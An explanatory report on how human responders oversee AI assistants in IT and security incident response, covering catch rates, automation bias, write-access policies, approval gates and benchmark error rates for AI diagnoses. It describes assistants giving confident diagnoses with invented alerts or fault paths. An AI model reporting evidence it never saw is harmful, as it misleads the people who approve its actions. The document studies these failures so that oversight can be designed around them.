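# Human oversight of AI-assisted incident response: whether responders catch the model's errors

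## Incident response and the AI assistant's place in it

Incident response is the urgent work of dealing with an unplanned failure of a computer service or a suspected security breach. Organisations that run online services usually keep a responder on duty, either an on-call engineer for service failures or a security analyst for possible attacks. For a long time, the responder did the whole investigation, using alarms and graphs supplied by software. Many companies now let an AI assistant built on a language model investigate first. The assistant produces a diagnosis, which is a hypothesis about what caused the incident, and proposes an action. The responder then decides whether to go ahead.

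The safety of this arrangement depends on the responder noticing when the assistant is wrong. An incident handled without an assistant is the easiest place to see what a responder would have to notice and where to look for it.

### A slow checkout

In a hypothetical incident, an online shop's developers release a new version of the checkout software at 14:00. At 14:12 the on-call engineer gets an automated alert that the slowest 5% of checkout requests are taking eight seconds or more, when they normally take under one. According to *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter from Google's guidance for the engineers who keep its services running, a good problem report gives the expected behaviour, the actual behaviour and, if possible, a way to reproduce the fault. This alert gives the expected and actual behaviour but no way to reproduce the fault.

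From here on the engineer works mostly from telemetry, the data a running system records about its own operation. Metrics are numbers over time, such as requests per second. Logs are line-by-line accounts of what each program did. A trace follows one customer's request through every component that handles it and shows how long each step took.

She starts with triage, which means deciding whether the alert is real, how serious it is and who should act. The metric for completed orders has fallen by a third in every country and on every browser, so the alert is real, the problem is costing money, and she is the one who should act.

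In a major outage, Google advises engineers to resist the instinct to look for the cause and first make the system work as well as it can: divert traffic, drop some of it, or switch off parts of the service to lighten the load, while keeping the logs for later. These actions are called mitigation, and they stop the harm whether or not anyone knows the cause. The chapter borrows a rule from flight training, where novices learn to fly the aeroplane before they troubleshoot it. The engineer switches off the "customers also bought" panel, which reads from the same database as the checkout. Response times drop to five seconds, which is still too slow, and she needs at least a rough diagnosis to reduce them further.

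Three explanations seem plausible. The marketing team emailed a discount code at 13:55, so there may be a surge of shoppers. The outside company that processes card payments may be slow. Or the new release may be at fault. She takes them in turn:

- The graph of requests per second is almost flat, up four per cent, which is no surge.
- A trace of one slow request shows a fifth of a second at the payment company and seven seconds waiting for the shop's own database.
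- The deployment record puts the release at 14:00, response times start to climb at 14:03, and the database log contains a slow query that did not exist in the old version.

She tests the remaining hypothesis by putting the old version back on one server. That server recovers within a minute, and the others do not. At 14:41 she restores the old version everywhere.

Google describes this procedure as the hypothetico-deductive method: propose causes, then look for evidence that would confirm or refute each one, either by observing the system or by changing it in a controlled way. The chapter recommends starting with recent changes, since working systems tend to keep working until something acts on them, but the cause may lie elsewhere. In one case from Google's cloud platform, an application's response times rose nearly tenfold and its processor use almost quadrupled. Neither of the usual causes,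 a traffic increase or a configuration change, seemed to explain the problem: the traffic spike was brief while the slowness lasted for days, the trouble began on a Saturday when nobody was releasing anything, and no other application on the same infrastructure suffered.

The developers repair the fault the next day by rewriting the query, and a review follows. Google's teams start a written postmortem as soon as an incident is over. It assigns no blame and covers detection and coordination as well as the fault itself. The resulting corrective tasks go into the team's backlog with agreed deadlines. The shop's only task might be to test new queries against a full-sized copy of the database.

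The review does not always settle what happened. Google warns that a cause is hard to prove definitively in a live system, because several factors may have acted together or because engineers can't risk breaking the service again to find out. They often end up with only probable causes. This makes it hard to count an assistant's wrong diagnoses, since counting them requires knowing the right ones.

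### The same steps in a security operations centre

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that handles an organisation's security alerts. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides the team's work into detection, analysis and response, and its staff into four tiers. Tier 1 analysts, who are often junior, triage the alerts. Tier 2 investigates those that tier 1 escalates, tier 3 handles major incidents and hunts for intruders that no alert has revealed, and tier 4 manages the centre.

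Responders first have to decide whether there is an incident at all. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes incidents from events. An event is anything observable that happens on computing equipment, such as a login attempt, while an incident actually or imminently endangers information or systems, or breaks law or policy. Telling whether a worrying event is an incident often requires further analysis, which fills much of a tier 1 analyst's day.

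Suppose the same shop's SOC receives an alert that an accountant signed in from Lisbon at 9:05 and from Warsaw at 9:45. Nobody can travel that fast, so someone may have stolen the password. The analyst reads the sign-in log, checks whether both sessions came from the accountant's own laptop, and looks up the Warsaw address, which belongs to the company's private network. That network routes some staff through a Polish server. She writes a two-line explanation and closes the ticket. If the second sign-in had come from an unknown machine, she would have escalated it, and responders would have locked the account, removed whatever the intruder had left behind and restored the affected systems. Nelson and colleagues observe that recovery from a security incident now often takes weeks or months, whereas it once usually took a day or two.

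Most alerts, like the accountant's, are false positives, so a SOC usually closes the ticket and records a reason. Habibzadeh and colleagues describe so many false positives that real attacks are hard to find, and they link the monotony of tier 1 work to burnout and high turnover.

The engineer and the analyst both work against the clock with partial evidence, and further telemetry could refute either one's hypothesis. The large difference is how easily they discover a mistake. If the engineer acts on a wrong diagnosis, the response-time graph usually stays high, and she knows within minutes that she has to think again. An analyst who closes a real attack as a false alarm sees the same screen as after a correct decision, and the intruder has reasons to keep it that way. Responders checking an AI assistant's work therefore get some feedback about errors they missed in operations, but much less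 in security.

### How a tool-using agent investigates

A language model by itself takes in and generates text, and has no access to the shop's servers. Habibzadeh and colleagues describe an agent as a language model that developers have equipped with external tools so that it can carry out complex tasks. In incident response, most of these tools are queries that fetch a metric, search the logs, or list recent releases.

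The investigation runs as a loop. Software gives the model the text of the alert and a list of available tools. The model generates a request, such as one for checkout response times over the last hour. The software runs the query and adds the result to the model's input, and the model generates its next request based on that result. If response times began to climb at 14:03, the model may request the releases between 13:30 and 14:05, and then the database log. Eventually it generates a report instead of another request. In a conventional diagnostic script, by contrast, a programmer sets the sequence of queries, or at least its branches, in advance.

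Developers can also let the agent search company documents, such as old postmortems. Habibzadeh and colleagues present this technique, retrieval-augmented generation, as a partial remedy for language models' lack of specialist knowledge and their tendency to produce plausible but false statements.

The agent can base its diagnosis only on what it queried and what the software supplied, so failing to open a single graph can leave a wrong hypothesis uncorrected. The responder usually starts with the finished report, which can read as smoothly when it is based on three queries as when it is based on thirty.

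### Four stages and the co-pilot model

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a useful way to describe how much of an incident the machine handles. It divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the others.

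| Stage | Slow checkout | Suspicious sign-in | Co-pilot model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Pull metrics, logs and traces | Pull sign-in and device records | Assistant |
| Analysing it | "The new query is slow" | "The address is our own network" | Assistant, subject to the responder's check |
| Selecting an action | Restore the old version | Close the ticket | Assistant proposes, responder decides |
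| Carrying it out | Run the rollback | Record the closure | Responder, or software after approval |

In the co-pilot model, then, the assistant investigates and proposes while a human decides. Actual products vary in where they draw the line.

The degree of automation is how much of this sequence the machine performs. It rises when the machine does more within a stage or takes on later stages. It is a ranking, not a quantity, and some pairs of tools can't be clearly ranked. A tool that names the cause and proposes a rollback is more automated than one that only names the cause. But there is no clear ranking between a tool that diagnoses fully but proposes no actions and one that leaves the diagnosis to the engineer but offers her a menu of possible actions.

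Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The engineer at the shop used to form hypotheses and test them. With a co-pilot, she receives one hypothesis, already written up, and has to decide whether to believe it. A person may be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

### Verification, and how it fails

In a second version of the checkout incident, an AI assistant investigates and gets the cause wrong. It finds the 13:55 marketing email and a sharp rise in open database connections, but it never queries requests per second. It reports that a surge of shoppers caused the incident and proposes adding twenty servers. The explanation is coherent and the evidence is real, but adding servers would do harm because each one would open more connections to a database already under strain.

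**Verification** means checking a diagnosis against evidence other than the assistant's wording. The engineer is verifying when she opens the graph of requests per second and sees that it is flat. Rereading the report or asking the assistant whether it is sure does not count. A graph that the assistant attached is a middle case, because the numbers come from the system but the assistant chose them. A rise in database connections, for example, fits a surge and a slow query equally well. Google's standard applies here, that a good test should rule one group of explanations in and another out.

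Researchers can measure this behaviour quite directly. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The raw readings stayed hidden until a participant clicked on them, so they could record what share of the necessary readings each participant opened before accepting or rejecting a diagnosis.

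A **commission error** occurs when a responder follows the assistant's wrong advice, as when the engineer adds the twenty servers. Reichenbach and colleagues distinguish three ways this can happen. At the shop, the engineer may never open the request graph. She may open it out of habit but take nothing in. Or she may see that the line is flat but approve the servers anyway, because she thinks the assistant must have detected something she missed. An audit that records only which pages she opened would not detect the last two.

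An **omission error** occurs when a responder misses a problem because the assistant did not report it. Suppose the slow responses made some customers' browsers submit the payment again, and the shop charged them twice. The assistant's report covers response times but does not mention payments. The engineer fixes the slowness, closes the incident and hears about the double charges from angry customers. She could have confirmed that every sentence in the report was true and still made the error, because checking a diagnosis does not show what it leaves out.

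**Automation bias**, the tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than the available evidence warrants, is behind many errors of both types. The psychologists Mosier and Skitka, quoted by Reichenbach and colleagues, described people using such advice as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". If the assistant's last fifty diagnoses were right, the engineer has reason to expect the next one to be right too. Her trust becomes bias if she still accepts the report when the flat graph in front of her contradicts it. Commission errors can also occur without bias, because the telemetry may be too thin for anyone to tell the hypotheses apart.

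The **catch rate** is the share of the assistant's wrong diagnoses that the responder rejects before acting on them. If the shop's assistant makes forty wrong diagnoses in a year and the engineers reject thirty, the catch rate is 75 per cent, and the other ten are commission errors. In a laboratory, the experimenter plants the wrong diagnoses and so knows how many there are. The shop has to work out that number from reviews that may find only probable causes, and its SOC may never learn of an attack if the assistant labelled it harmless and the analyst closed the alert.

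An engineer can also get a perfect catch rate by rejecting every diagnosis, but then she gains nothing from the assistant. If she approves everything, she spends no time checking but catches no errors. The human check protects the shop only if she rejects the wrong diagnoses and accepts the right ones, and it is worthwhile only if this takes her less work than investigating alone. She was lucky that the assistant's mistake was an imagined surge of shoppers, because she could rule that out in seconds with a single graph. If it had blamed the wrong one of two new database queries, she might have had to repeat most of the investigation to find the error.

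## Dividing the work between assistant and responder

How easily a responder can catch an assistant's error depends in large part on choices an organisation makes before any incident: when the assistant starts, what it can read and change, how it reports, and who has the final say. These choices affect how much the responder already knows when the diagnosis arrives and how much damage a wrong diagnosis can do.

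### Starting on request or on every alert

An assistant that works on request does nothing until a responder asks it a question. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells an assistant, DevOps Agent, that can work this way. According to *What's new*, AWS's list of changes to the product, engineers have been able to start a conversation with it from a Slack channel since September 2026. A responder can look at a few graphs first, form a hypothesis and then ask for help with it.

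The same product can also start by itself. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes how this works for a firewall fault. A monitoring alarm goes off, a notification service passes it to a small program, and the program sends the details to the agent, which begins investigating.

The main reason to start the diagnosis automatically is to save time. In a post for CNCF (2026), a foundation that hosts open-source infrastructure projects, one team says that its first pass over an alert took fifteen to twenty minutes every time, and that it wanted the result to appear unprompted in the alert's Slack thread. Birol Yildiz, who runs the incident-response company iLert, says in SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE* that he wants the diagnosis finished by the time the responder reaches a laptop. His better-organised customers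 acknowledge an alert within two minutes, and he allows another two for a person woken at 3 a.m. to get to the laptop. He admits that the diagnosis sometimes takes ten minutes.

If iLert meets that target, the responder reads a diagnosis before she has seen any telemetry. At the online shop, she would read that there was a surge of shoppers before seeing anything that might make her doubt it. Starting investigations automatically also creates more reports for someone to read, and it can cost money. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS now charges for DevOps Agent by the second, so a badly set alarm could trigger a paid investigation each time it goes off.

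*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes an agent that commented on every ticket at one AWS team, at an average cost of only 1.2 US cents per incident. Half of its first comments arrived within 36 seconds. Eight engineers took weekly turns on call, and the researchers told them that they remained the decision-makers. Over 17 weeks and 232 tickets, the weekly average time to resolve an alarm ticket ranged from less than a day to almost thirteen days. With that much variation and no comparison group, the study can't establish whether the fast comments helped. D'Antonio and Xie later wished they had recorded the time to diagnosis, which an early comment is more likely to affect than the time to resolution.

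### What the assistant may read

When AWS's agent investigates a firewall fault, the data it reads include firewall and network-traffic logs, routing tables, firewall rules and recent configuration changes, according to Help Net Security. It can also connect to code repositories and deployment records. This breadth matters because the cause of an incident often lies in a different system from the symptom. DQ Channels' *Agent-to-Agent integration between New Relic and AWS DevOps agent accelerates incident resolution* reports that the monitoring company New Relic has a link in public preview that lets its agent and AWS's exchange telemetry and change records while they investigate together.

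An assistant with read access can use only what the system records. The team that wrote for CNCF has full logs and traces for some parts of its system, but only metrics and basic status commands for others. A diagnosis of the poorly recorded parts rests on less evidence, so the responder needs to know which part it concerns. Agents can also draw on written knowledge. Jonas Cronholm-Lundin, head of platform at the Swedish payments company Getswish, recommends collecting postmortems and curating runbooks, which are written instructions for handling known problems, for agents to use later (TechTarget's *Datadog shops* covered his conference talk in June 2026). An outdated runbook will mislead an agent as easily as it would a new employee, and perhaps more easily.

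More data can also make the diagnosis worse. In *How we built an AI SRE agent*, Shan and Ratchford describe an early version of the assistant sold by their employer, the monitoring company Datadog. It ran twelve queries about a delay in a message-processing system, and one found the cause. But other queries returned alarming errors from a neighbouring service, and when the model summarised all the results together, it named the wrong cause. Datadog's later version tests one hypothesis at a time with targeted queries.

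Read access also carries a risk of disclosure. Administrators can give AWS's agent additional permission to decrypt data, and what an agent reads may end up in a ticket that many people can open. A cautious organisation will therefore keep some systems closed to the assistant. It should also ensure that responders can open whatever the assistant can. A junior analyst who lacks permission to see the sign-in log can't verify a diagnosis based on it, even if the assistant cites it carefully.

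### What the assistant may change

A wrong diagnosis from an assistant that can only read does no harm until a person acts on it. Write access, meaning permission to change a running system, removes some or all of that delay. Four arrangements would play out differently in the slow checkout:

| What the assistant may change | What it does about the slow query | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|
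| Nothing | Reports the cause and suggests a rollback | Before running the rollback herself |
| A draft of the code | Writes a corrected query | Before the new code goes live |
| One operation at a time | Asks permission to restore the old version | Before the operation runs |
| Anything within set rules | Restores the old version | When writing the rules |

In a question-and-answer session in *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026), Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs, a consultancy that studies incidents, argues that AI tools should have read-only access. She considered an exception for trivial, low-risk cases but dropped it because she thinks any write access powerful enough to be useful is likely to be dangerous. She adds that incidents are confusing enough without responders having to undo a bizarre decision made at machine speed.

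Her second point is that the assistant's action can make the incident harder to diagnose, as well as doing direct damage. If the shop's assistant adds twenty servers, database connections jump, and the same graphs now show two problems. The engineer has to work out which part of the trouble was there before the assistant acted.

But waiting for a human prolongs the problem for customers. The shop's engineer restored the old version 29 minutes after the alert. An assistant with permission to undo recent releases might have done it twenty minutes sooner, and if it turned out that the release hadn't caused the problem, she could have put it back. The case for write access is strongest for actions like this, which are easy to reverse. Even a rollback isn't always one of them, since the old version may not run if the release changed the database format.

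Krafton, the Seoul company behind the game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, also divides the work by whether an action can be reversed. Its engineer Junghun Kim said at the conference covered by TechTarget that AI can still misjudge an incident, and that the risk is too high if it then takes a critical action that is hard to roll back. Krafton would like to use autonomous agents some day, but for now its AI tools help people debug across several data sources and draft postmortems, runbooks and handover notes.

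Krafton's results have improved under this policy. It had 107 incidents in 2024 and 24 in the first months of 2026. The average time to detect an incident fell from 8.8 minutes to 1.6, and the average time to repair one fell from 53.5 minutes to 10.3. Kim credits the company's response platform, including its code ownership records, severity levels and guardrails, rather than "some sort of AI magic". The figures suggest that a company can greatly shorten its incidents without letting an assistant make repairs, though they come from only one company, and the 2026 incidents may differ in kind from those of 2024.

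**Drafting the repair.** In a middle arrangement, the assistant writes a fix and submits it as a pull request, a proposed code change that a colleague reviews before it takes effect. AWS publishes instructions for a setup in which a coding agent works unattended on a separate copy of the code, a developer reviews the result, and the usual deployment software releases it after approval. A team at the software company LaunchDarkly built three agents that go from an alert to an open pull request without routine human intervention. One agent reviews another's plan before any fix goes to the on-call engineer.

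Reviewing the assistant's fix as a pull request fits developers' existing habits and shows them exactly which lines would change. But the human check comes at the end, so a reviewer can confirm that the new code works as described and still miss that it fixes the wrong problem. In the checkout incident, a well-written change that handled more shoppers could pass review without fixing the slow query.

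Older AWS guidance advised customers to limit its agent to read-only permissions. In August 2026, the company introduced directed actions, which are operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. Those that create or modify anything are off by default. If a customer enables them, the agent pauses before each one and waits for a decision, which AWS's *ApprovalAction* defines as either approved or rejected. Classmethod's hands-on test, *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, explains that AWS issues temporary credentials covering only the approved operation, so approving one firewall change does not permit others. This limits the damage from a bad approval, but the approved change itself may still be wrong.

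**Repairs under standing rules.** Some of the products at AWS's re:Invent conference in December 2026 went further. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the start-up NeuBird had launched a product that makes its agent the incident commander, the person who coordinates a response, and calls in humans when it needs their judgement. NeuBird's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, claimed that the agent can find a security patch and install it "in a matter of milliseconds to seconds", subject to the customer's policies and approvals. This is a seller's claim, and the outlet that published it was a paid media partner of the conference. Nobody can read a patch in milliseconds, so approval at that speed has to come from a rule that somebody wrote earlier.

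AWS released Ops Agent, the successor to DevOps Agent, at re:Invent. According to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026), it can review changes before they go live and help investigate and resolve problems. Delta Air Lines, a customer that also spoke at the conference, was more cautious. It runs its AI agents under human supervision and has built a switch that cuts off traffic to an agent within seconds if its evaluation scores cross a threshold.

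### The form of the report, and who decides

Most assistants post their findings where responders already work, in the ticket or the chat thread. Choosing the length of the report is harder. Long finds that an AI's "wall of text" takes much more effort to evaluate during an incident than a colleague's short statement, because people have a sense of how far to trust each other. They give more weight to an engineer who has known the system for five years than to a new hire. Long's colleague John Allspaw adds, in the session Salter published, that trust also depends on how a person explains reaching a conclusion. An assistant that writes with equal confidence about everything gives the responder few of these cues.

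A short report is quicker to read but leaves out more of the evidence. Since August 2026, AWS DevOps Agent has had a summary page with the current impact, suspected cause, next steps and supporting evidence, while a separate timeline holds the full record. AWS says the agent's mitigation plans include actions to resolve the incident, confirm that the repair worked and undo it if necessary. The last two can help a responder who has approved a wrong diagnosis discover the mistake and reverse the repair.

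In July 2026 AWS merged investigation and mitigation into one automated flow, and a proposed repair now appears directly in the view of an alarm's investigation. The responder can still review and refine the repair before applying it, but because she sees it alongside the diagnosis, it takes some discipline to judge the diagnosis first. A later change is more helpful to a sceptical responder. Since October she can branch off from any point in an investigation and pursue a different explanation without altering the original.

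The person who approves an action is usually also responsible for it. AWS records the name of the person who gave each approval, and Amazon's documentation for its coding agent, Kiro, states that users are responsible for everything the agent does. Some developers quoted by InfoQ complained that DevOps Agent lacked a model of accountability. Recording the approver's name establishes who is to blame, but that person can exercise real judgement only if the report and the available time allow it.

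Marc Brooker, a senior engineer at AWS, prefers to put people "on the loop" instead of in it. In Mint's *Amazon offers trustworthy AI agents with humans in charge*, he explains that managers define in advance what an agent may do and which data it may reach. The on-call engineer then has fewer actions to approve, but nobody is assigned to reject a wrong diagnosis within those limits, so a catch rate has little meaning there. A bad rule also affects every incident it covers, rather than just one as a bad approval would.

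### The Kiro team's ticket queue

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) is an Amazon team's detailed account of an arrangement near the cautious end of this range. The team runs the servers that pass requests from Kiro's users to language models from several companies, and an agent built with Kiro now investigates the team's tickets. Somarouthu is a developer writing about Kiro on Kiro's website, so his figures deserve the caution due to any company's account of its own product.

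When an alarm opens a ticket, a program that watches the queue starts a separate agent session for it. The agent can query cloud accounts with read-only credentials and is connected to logs, tickets, deployment records, code reviews and Slack. It also has 107 playbooks, each for one kind of situation. Only the index stays in the model's input, and the agent opens the full text of a playbook when a ticket matches it. According to Somarouthu, putting every instruction into one long prompt fails at about the tenth runbook, because instructions for alarms that never went off crowd out the rest.

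His main example began at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when an alarm reported that a model's responses were stopping midway. A diagnosis appeared on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It listed the cause as either a software bug or capacity scaling, confirmed that customers were affected, marked the other hypotheses as ruled out and recommended a next step. The on-call engineer had to type one sentence, either to escalate the problem or to have the bug addressed.

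Somarouthu calls this diagnosis "defensible", which is a lower standard than correct. The engineer had a real decision to make, but only between two options the agent had framed. If the true cause was something else, she would have had to find it among the hypotheses the agent had dismissed, or think of it herself.

The team has made some of that checking easier by linking every claim in the report to the query that produced it, so the engineer can see the system's own numbers. To find out which graphs the agent never opened, she would need the log of every step, which the team also keeps, but few people will read it all at a quarter to three in the morning.

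The links were most useful in an investigation from the week before. An alarm suggested that a newly added model was short of capacity everywhere. The agent matched each error to the record of where the request had gone, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the isolated groups of servers, while the rest had none. A general shortage would hardly produce that pattern. An engineer who doubted the finding could count the errors by group and know within a minute or so whether to rule out a general shortage. Assembling the data was the laborious part, because it meant joining records from different sources during an incident.

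When a judgement call remains ambiguous after all the queries, the system sends the question to models from three providers at once and treats disagreement among them as a reason to gather more evidence. That is sensible. Agreement deserves less weight and doesn't count as verification, because three models that receive the same incomplete evidence can easily make the same mistake.

The agent only reads data in 96.9% of its tool calls. Somarouthu gives this as one reason the work suits an agent, since reading is safe and reversible and the team can put controls on the other calls. But the number of calls is a rough measure of risk, because one careless change can do more harm than thousands of queries. The agent's read-only credentials also cover only the cloud accounts, and it does write elsewhere. It posts on tickets, files escalations with other teams, and corrects documentation that has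 misled it. The team had to add a shared tracker so that ten agents looking at the same incident would file one escalation instead of ten.

The agent's memory was a weak point. When an engineer corrects the agent, the system stores the correction as a lesson and adds it to every future session. Somarouthu acknowledges that the pipeline for capturing lessons once accepted whatever text was pending. Read-only access to production doesn't prevent this kind of error, because the bad entry goes into the agent's own instructions. A stray remark stored as a lesson can affect later investigations of unrelated tickets, and an engineer reviewing the resulting reports would have little reason to suspect it. New playbooks get a stronger check, because engineers review the agent's drafts much as they review code.

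### From investigator to reviewer

An engineer who investigates an incident herself also knows which explanations failed, which graphs looked odd and where she took shortcuts. Somebody who starts from the assistant's brief has to recover that knowledge or do without it. In the Kiro team's example, the 13 minutes and 35 seconds cover only the agent's work, not any time spent checking it.

A reviewer also needs a different method from an investigator. Repeating the whole investigation would waste the assistant's work, so she has to first test the claim on which the proposed action depends. She also has to consider what the report leaves out, such as the double charges in the checkout example, and think of at least one rival explanation with a fluent account of another in front of her. An investigator comes up with rival explanations with little extra effort because her early guesses so often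 fail.

Engineers do some of the work between incidents. Somarouthu describes the rules that guide the Kiro agent as human judgements made once and applied from then on, so an engineer who edits them helps decide how later incidents are handled. D'Antonio and Xie's agent also compares its first comment on each ticket with the eventual resolution and suggests improvements to the runbooks, which gives engineers more text to review. Engineers who spend their time this way may lose practice at investigating. An attendee at the conference raised the same concern with TechTarget.

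The reviewer is also supposed to tell the system when it was wrong. Since September 2026, AWS's agent has stored corrective feedback on an investigation so that it can avoid the same mistake when that alarm returns. But people often don't give feedback. Yildiz told SE Radio that iLert can measure the speed of its analyses perfectly but their accuracy less well, because measuring accuracy depends on users pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and they don't, even when prompted. Without that feedback, a company has only a vague idea of how often its engineers should have rejected the assistant's analyses.

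### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article names automation bias as something they should stay aware of. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

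Most incident-response assistants probably fall outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An online shop's assistant is none of these. The Act's preamble also excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, which seems to leave out a typical SOC assistant. Assistants that can act on the systems of a power network or a large data centre are more plausible candidates, because a malfunction there could endanger people or property. Even these are high-risk under this heading only if they count as safety components, and an assistant that only writes diagnoses is hard to describe as one.

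The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

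## How often the assistant's diagnosis is wrong, and how

In tests published in 2026, AI assistants got the cause of an incident wrong in anywhere from a quarter of cases to nearly all of them. The range is wide because the researchers gave the assistants very different evidence and defined a correct answer differently.

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) gave models the least evidence. It took 950 incident reports published by five cloud services, deleted the sentences that gave away the cause, and had language models name the cause from a title and a short summary. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) supplied the alerts from each fault and a map of how the system's components depend on one another. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) was done at Volvo's autonomous vehicle business, which runs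 driverless mining trucks, and gave agents the bug ticket, the truck's recording and the source code.

The last row of the table shows a score on *OpenRCA*, a benchmark, or standard set of test problems with known answers. It contains 335 failures from three enterprise software systems, with over 68 gigabytes of telemetry. The score comes from LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* results page.

| Test | Evidence | Model | What counted as right | Wrong |
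|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | Title and summary | GPT-4.1 and two open models | Same cause as the official report, even if details are missing | 74% |
| Riddell and colleagues, system of 24 components | Alerts and system map | Qwen 3 32B, the best of six open models | First answer has the right component and type of fault | 69% |
| Riddell and colleagues, system of 60 components | Alerts and system map | Qwen 3 32B | First answer has the right component and type of fault | 96.5% |
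| Seegers and colleagues | Ticket, vehicle recording, code | Claude Sonnet 5 | An expert accepts any of three answers | 25% or 67%, depending on the expert |
| LLM Stats, on OpenRCA | Logs, metrics and traces | Claude Opus 4.6 | Every part of the answer matches | 65% |

### Reading the error rates

Tran and colleagues graded 375 diagnoses by hand, 125 from each of three models, and accepted 99. Only seven of those were precise, and most of the others had the right general cause but left out details. They used only automatic scoring for a newer model, GPT-5.2.

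An experienced engineer would struggle with the same material. In one of the reports, Gmail delivered messages late around the world and rejected some of them. The cause was a configuration change, which nobody could have established from that description. The 74% therefore probably overstates how often an assistant is wrong when it can query logs. It is more worrying for responders that the models declined to name a cause in only 16 of the 375 cases, despite having very little to go on. An assistant looking into a poorly recorded part of a system may also offer a diagnosis without enough evidence.

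The models did about as badly at proposing a mitigation, with 97 of 375 right. But GPT-4.1 got 49 of its 125 mitigations right and only 34 of its causes, perhaps because an action such as a rollback can work even if the diagnosis is wrong.

Riddell and colleagues ran 48,000 simulations, but these covered only 300 different faults. All six models were open ones from 2024 and 2025, which companies can download and run themselves. They are probably weaker than the models behind most commercial assistants. In the smaller system, the best model found the right component and type of fault 31% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. In the larger system, the figures were 3.5% and 0.1%. Allowing three answers instead of one raised the best scores only to 36% in the smaller system and about 9% in the larger one.

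Letting the models investigate step by step did not reliably help. In the smaller system, the best model did slightly better when it received all the evidence at once than when it made its own queries. Withholding the traces also often improved the answers. The researchers found that the models focused on which service had called which and overlooked other connections, such as two services running on the same machine.

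OpenRCA results show how quickly such figures go out of date. The best early result was 11.34%, from Claude 3.5 working with an agent that wrote small programs to search the telemetry. A slide in Budichenko's *AI Agents for Incident Response*, at SREcon in 2026, still gave that figure without saying how old it was. By June 2026, LLM Stats listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%, about three times as high. The page listed no other models, so it is limited evidence of where the benchmark stands, but *DataTrace* (2026), published in November, also puts strong models at "well under half" of the cases.

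Another benchmark, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (May 2026), tests agents on incidents in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers. The leading models at the time scored below 50%.

A team that buys a commercial assistant should therefore be ready for half or more of the assistant's first diagnoses to be wrong when the fault is hard and unfamiliar. Stronger models have come out since these tests and may do better. Assistants are probably also more accurate on familiar alerts with a good runbook, but none of these tests measures those separately.

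### The kinds of error

In July 2022, customers of two Google services could not attach files to support requests for five and a half hours. The cause was a configuration change to a load balancer, the component that spreads requests across servers. One of the diagnoses that Tran and colleagues graded attributed the problem to a failure in the file upload functionality, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database".

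The first half of this diagnosis **restates the symptom as the cause**: customers couldn't upload files because file uploading had failed. A responder can spot this by crossing out everything she already knew from the alert and seeing what remains. A subtler version, which Riddell and colleagues call confused provenance, is to blame the component that reported the problem. At the online shop, this would mean blaming the checkout software because it raised the alarm, when it was only waiting for the database.

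The second half is **a vague cause that nobody can test**. "The backend service, API, or database" covers most of the software behind any website, so no single graph could prove it wrong. The proposed mitigation, finding the root cause and fixing it, was no better. The engineer can refute a specific claim like "the new query is slow" by timing the query. A vague diagnosis is less likely to cause a harmful action than a specific wrong one, but it leaves the responder with nearly the whole investigation to do.

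**Invented details** are more dangerous because they make a diagnosis look well supported. The graders found them in 84 of the 276 wrong diagnoses in CloudIR-Bench. Riddell and colleagues also found models citing alerts and measurements that did not exist. They required each diagnosis to include the path by which the fault had spread, but the smaller Qwen model often skipped the tools for looking up connections between components. In the 24-component system, 27% of its first answers named the right component and fault, but only 1% contained a path that existed. Most of its correct diagnoses therefore included a path that did not exist. A responder who checked the path would have rejected a correct diagnosis, and one who didn't would have been misled about how the system works.

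Assistants also stop at the first plausible explanation. In one test at Volvo, a truck drove onto a ramp edge that represented a forbidden drop-off. The software searched for impassable ground only below a certain speed, and the truck had briefly exceeded its speed limit, which switched off the search and hid the edge. The person who reported the incident had seen the truck speeding and blamed the speed control. A single agent with access to all the data produced three hypotheses, all of which treated the incident as a braking problem, in line with the reporter's theory.

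Seegers and colleagues had expected this, and their main design divides the work among several agents and shows the reporter's theory to only one. In this incident, an agent that had not seen the theory found the real fault. But in another, the only fully correct hypothesis came from the agent that had seen it. A responder who tells the assistant her hunch before the investigation may therefore get it back with supporting evidence, but leaving it out can deprive the assistant of a good lead.

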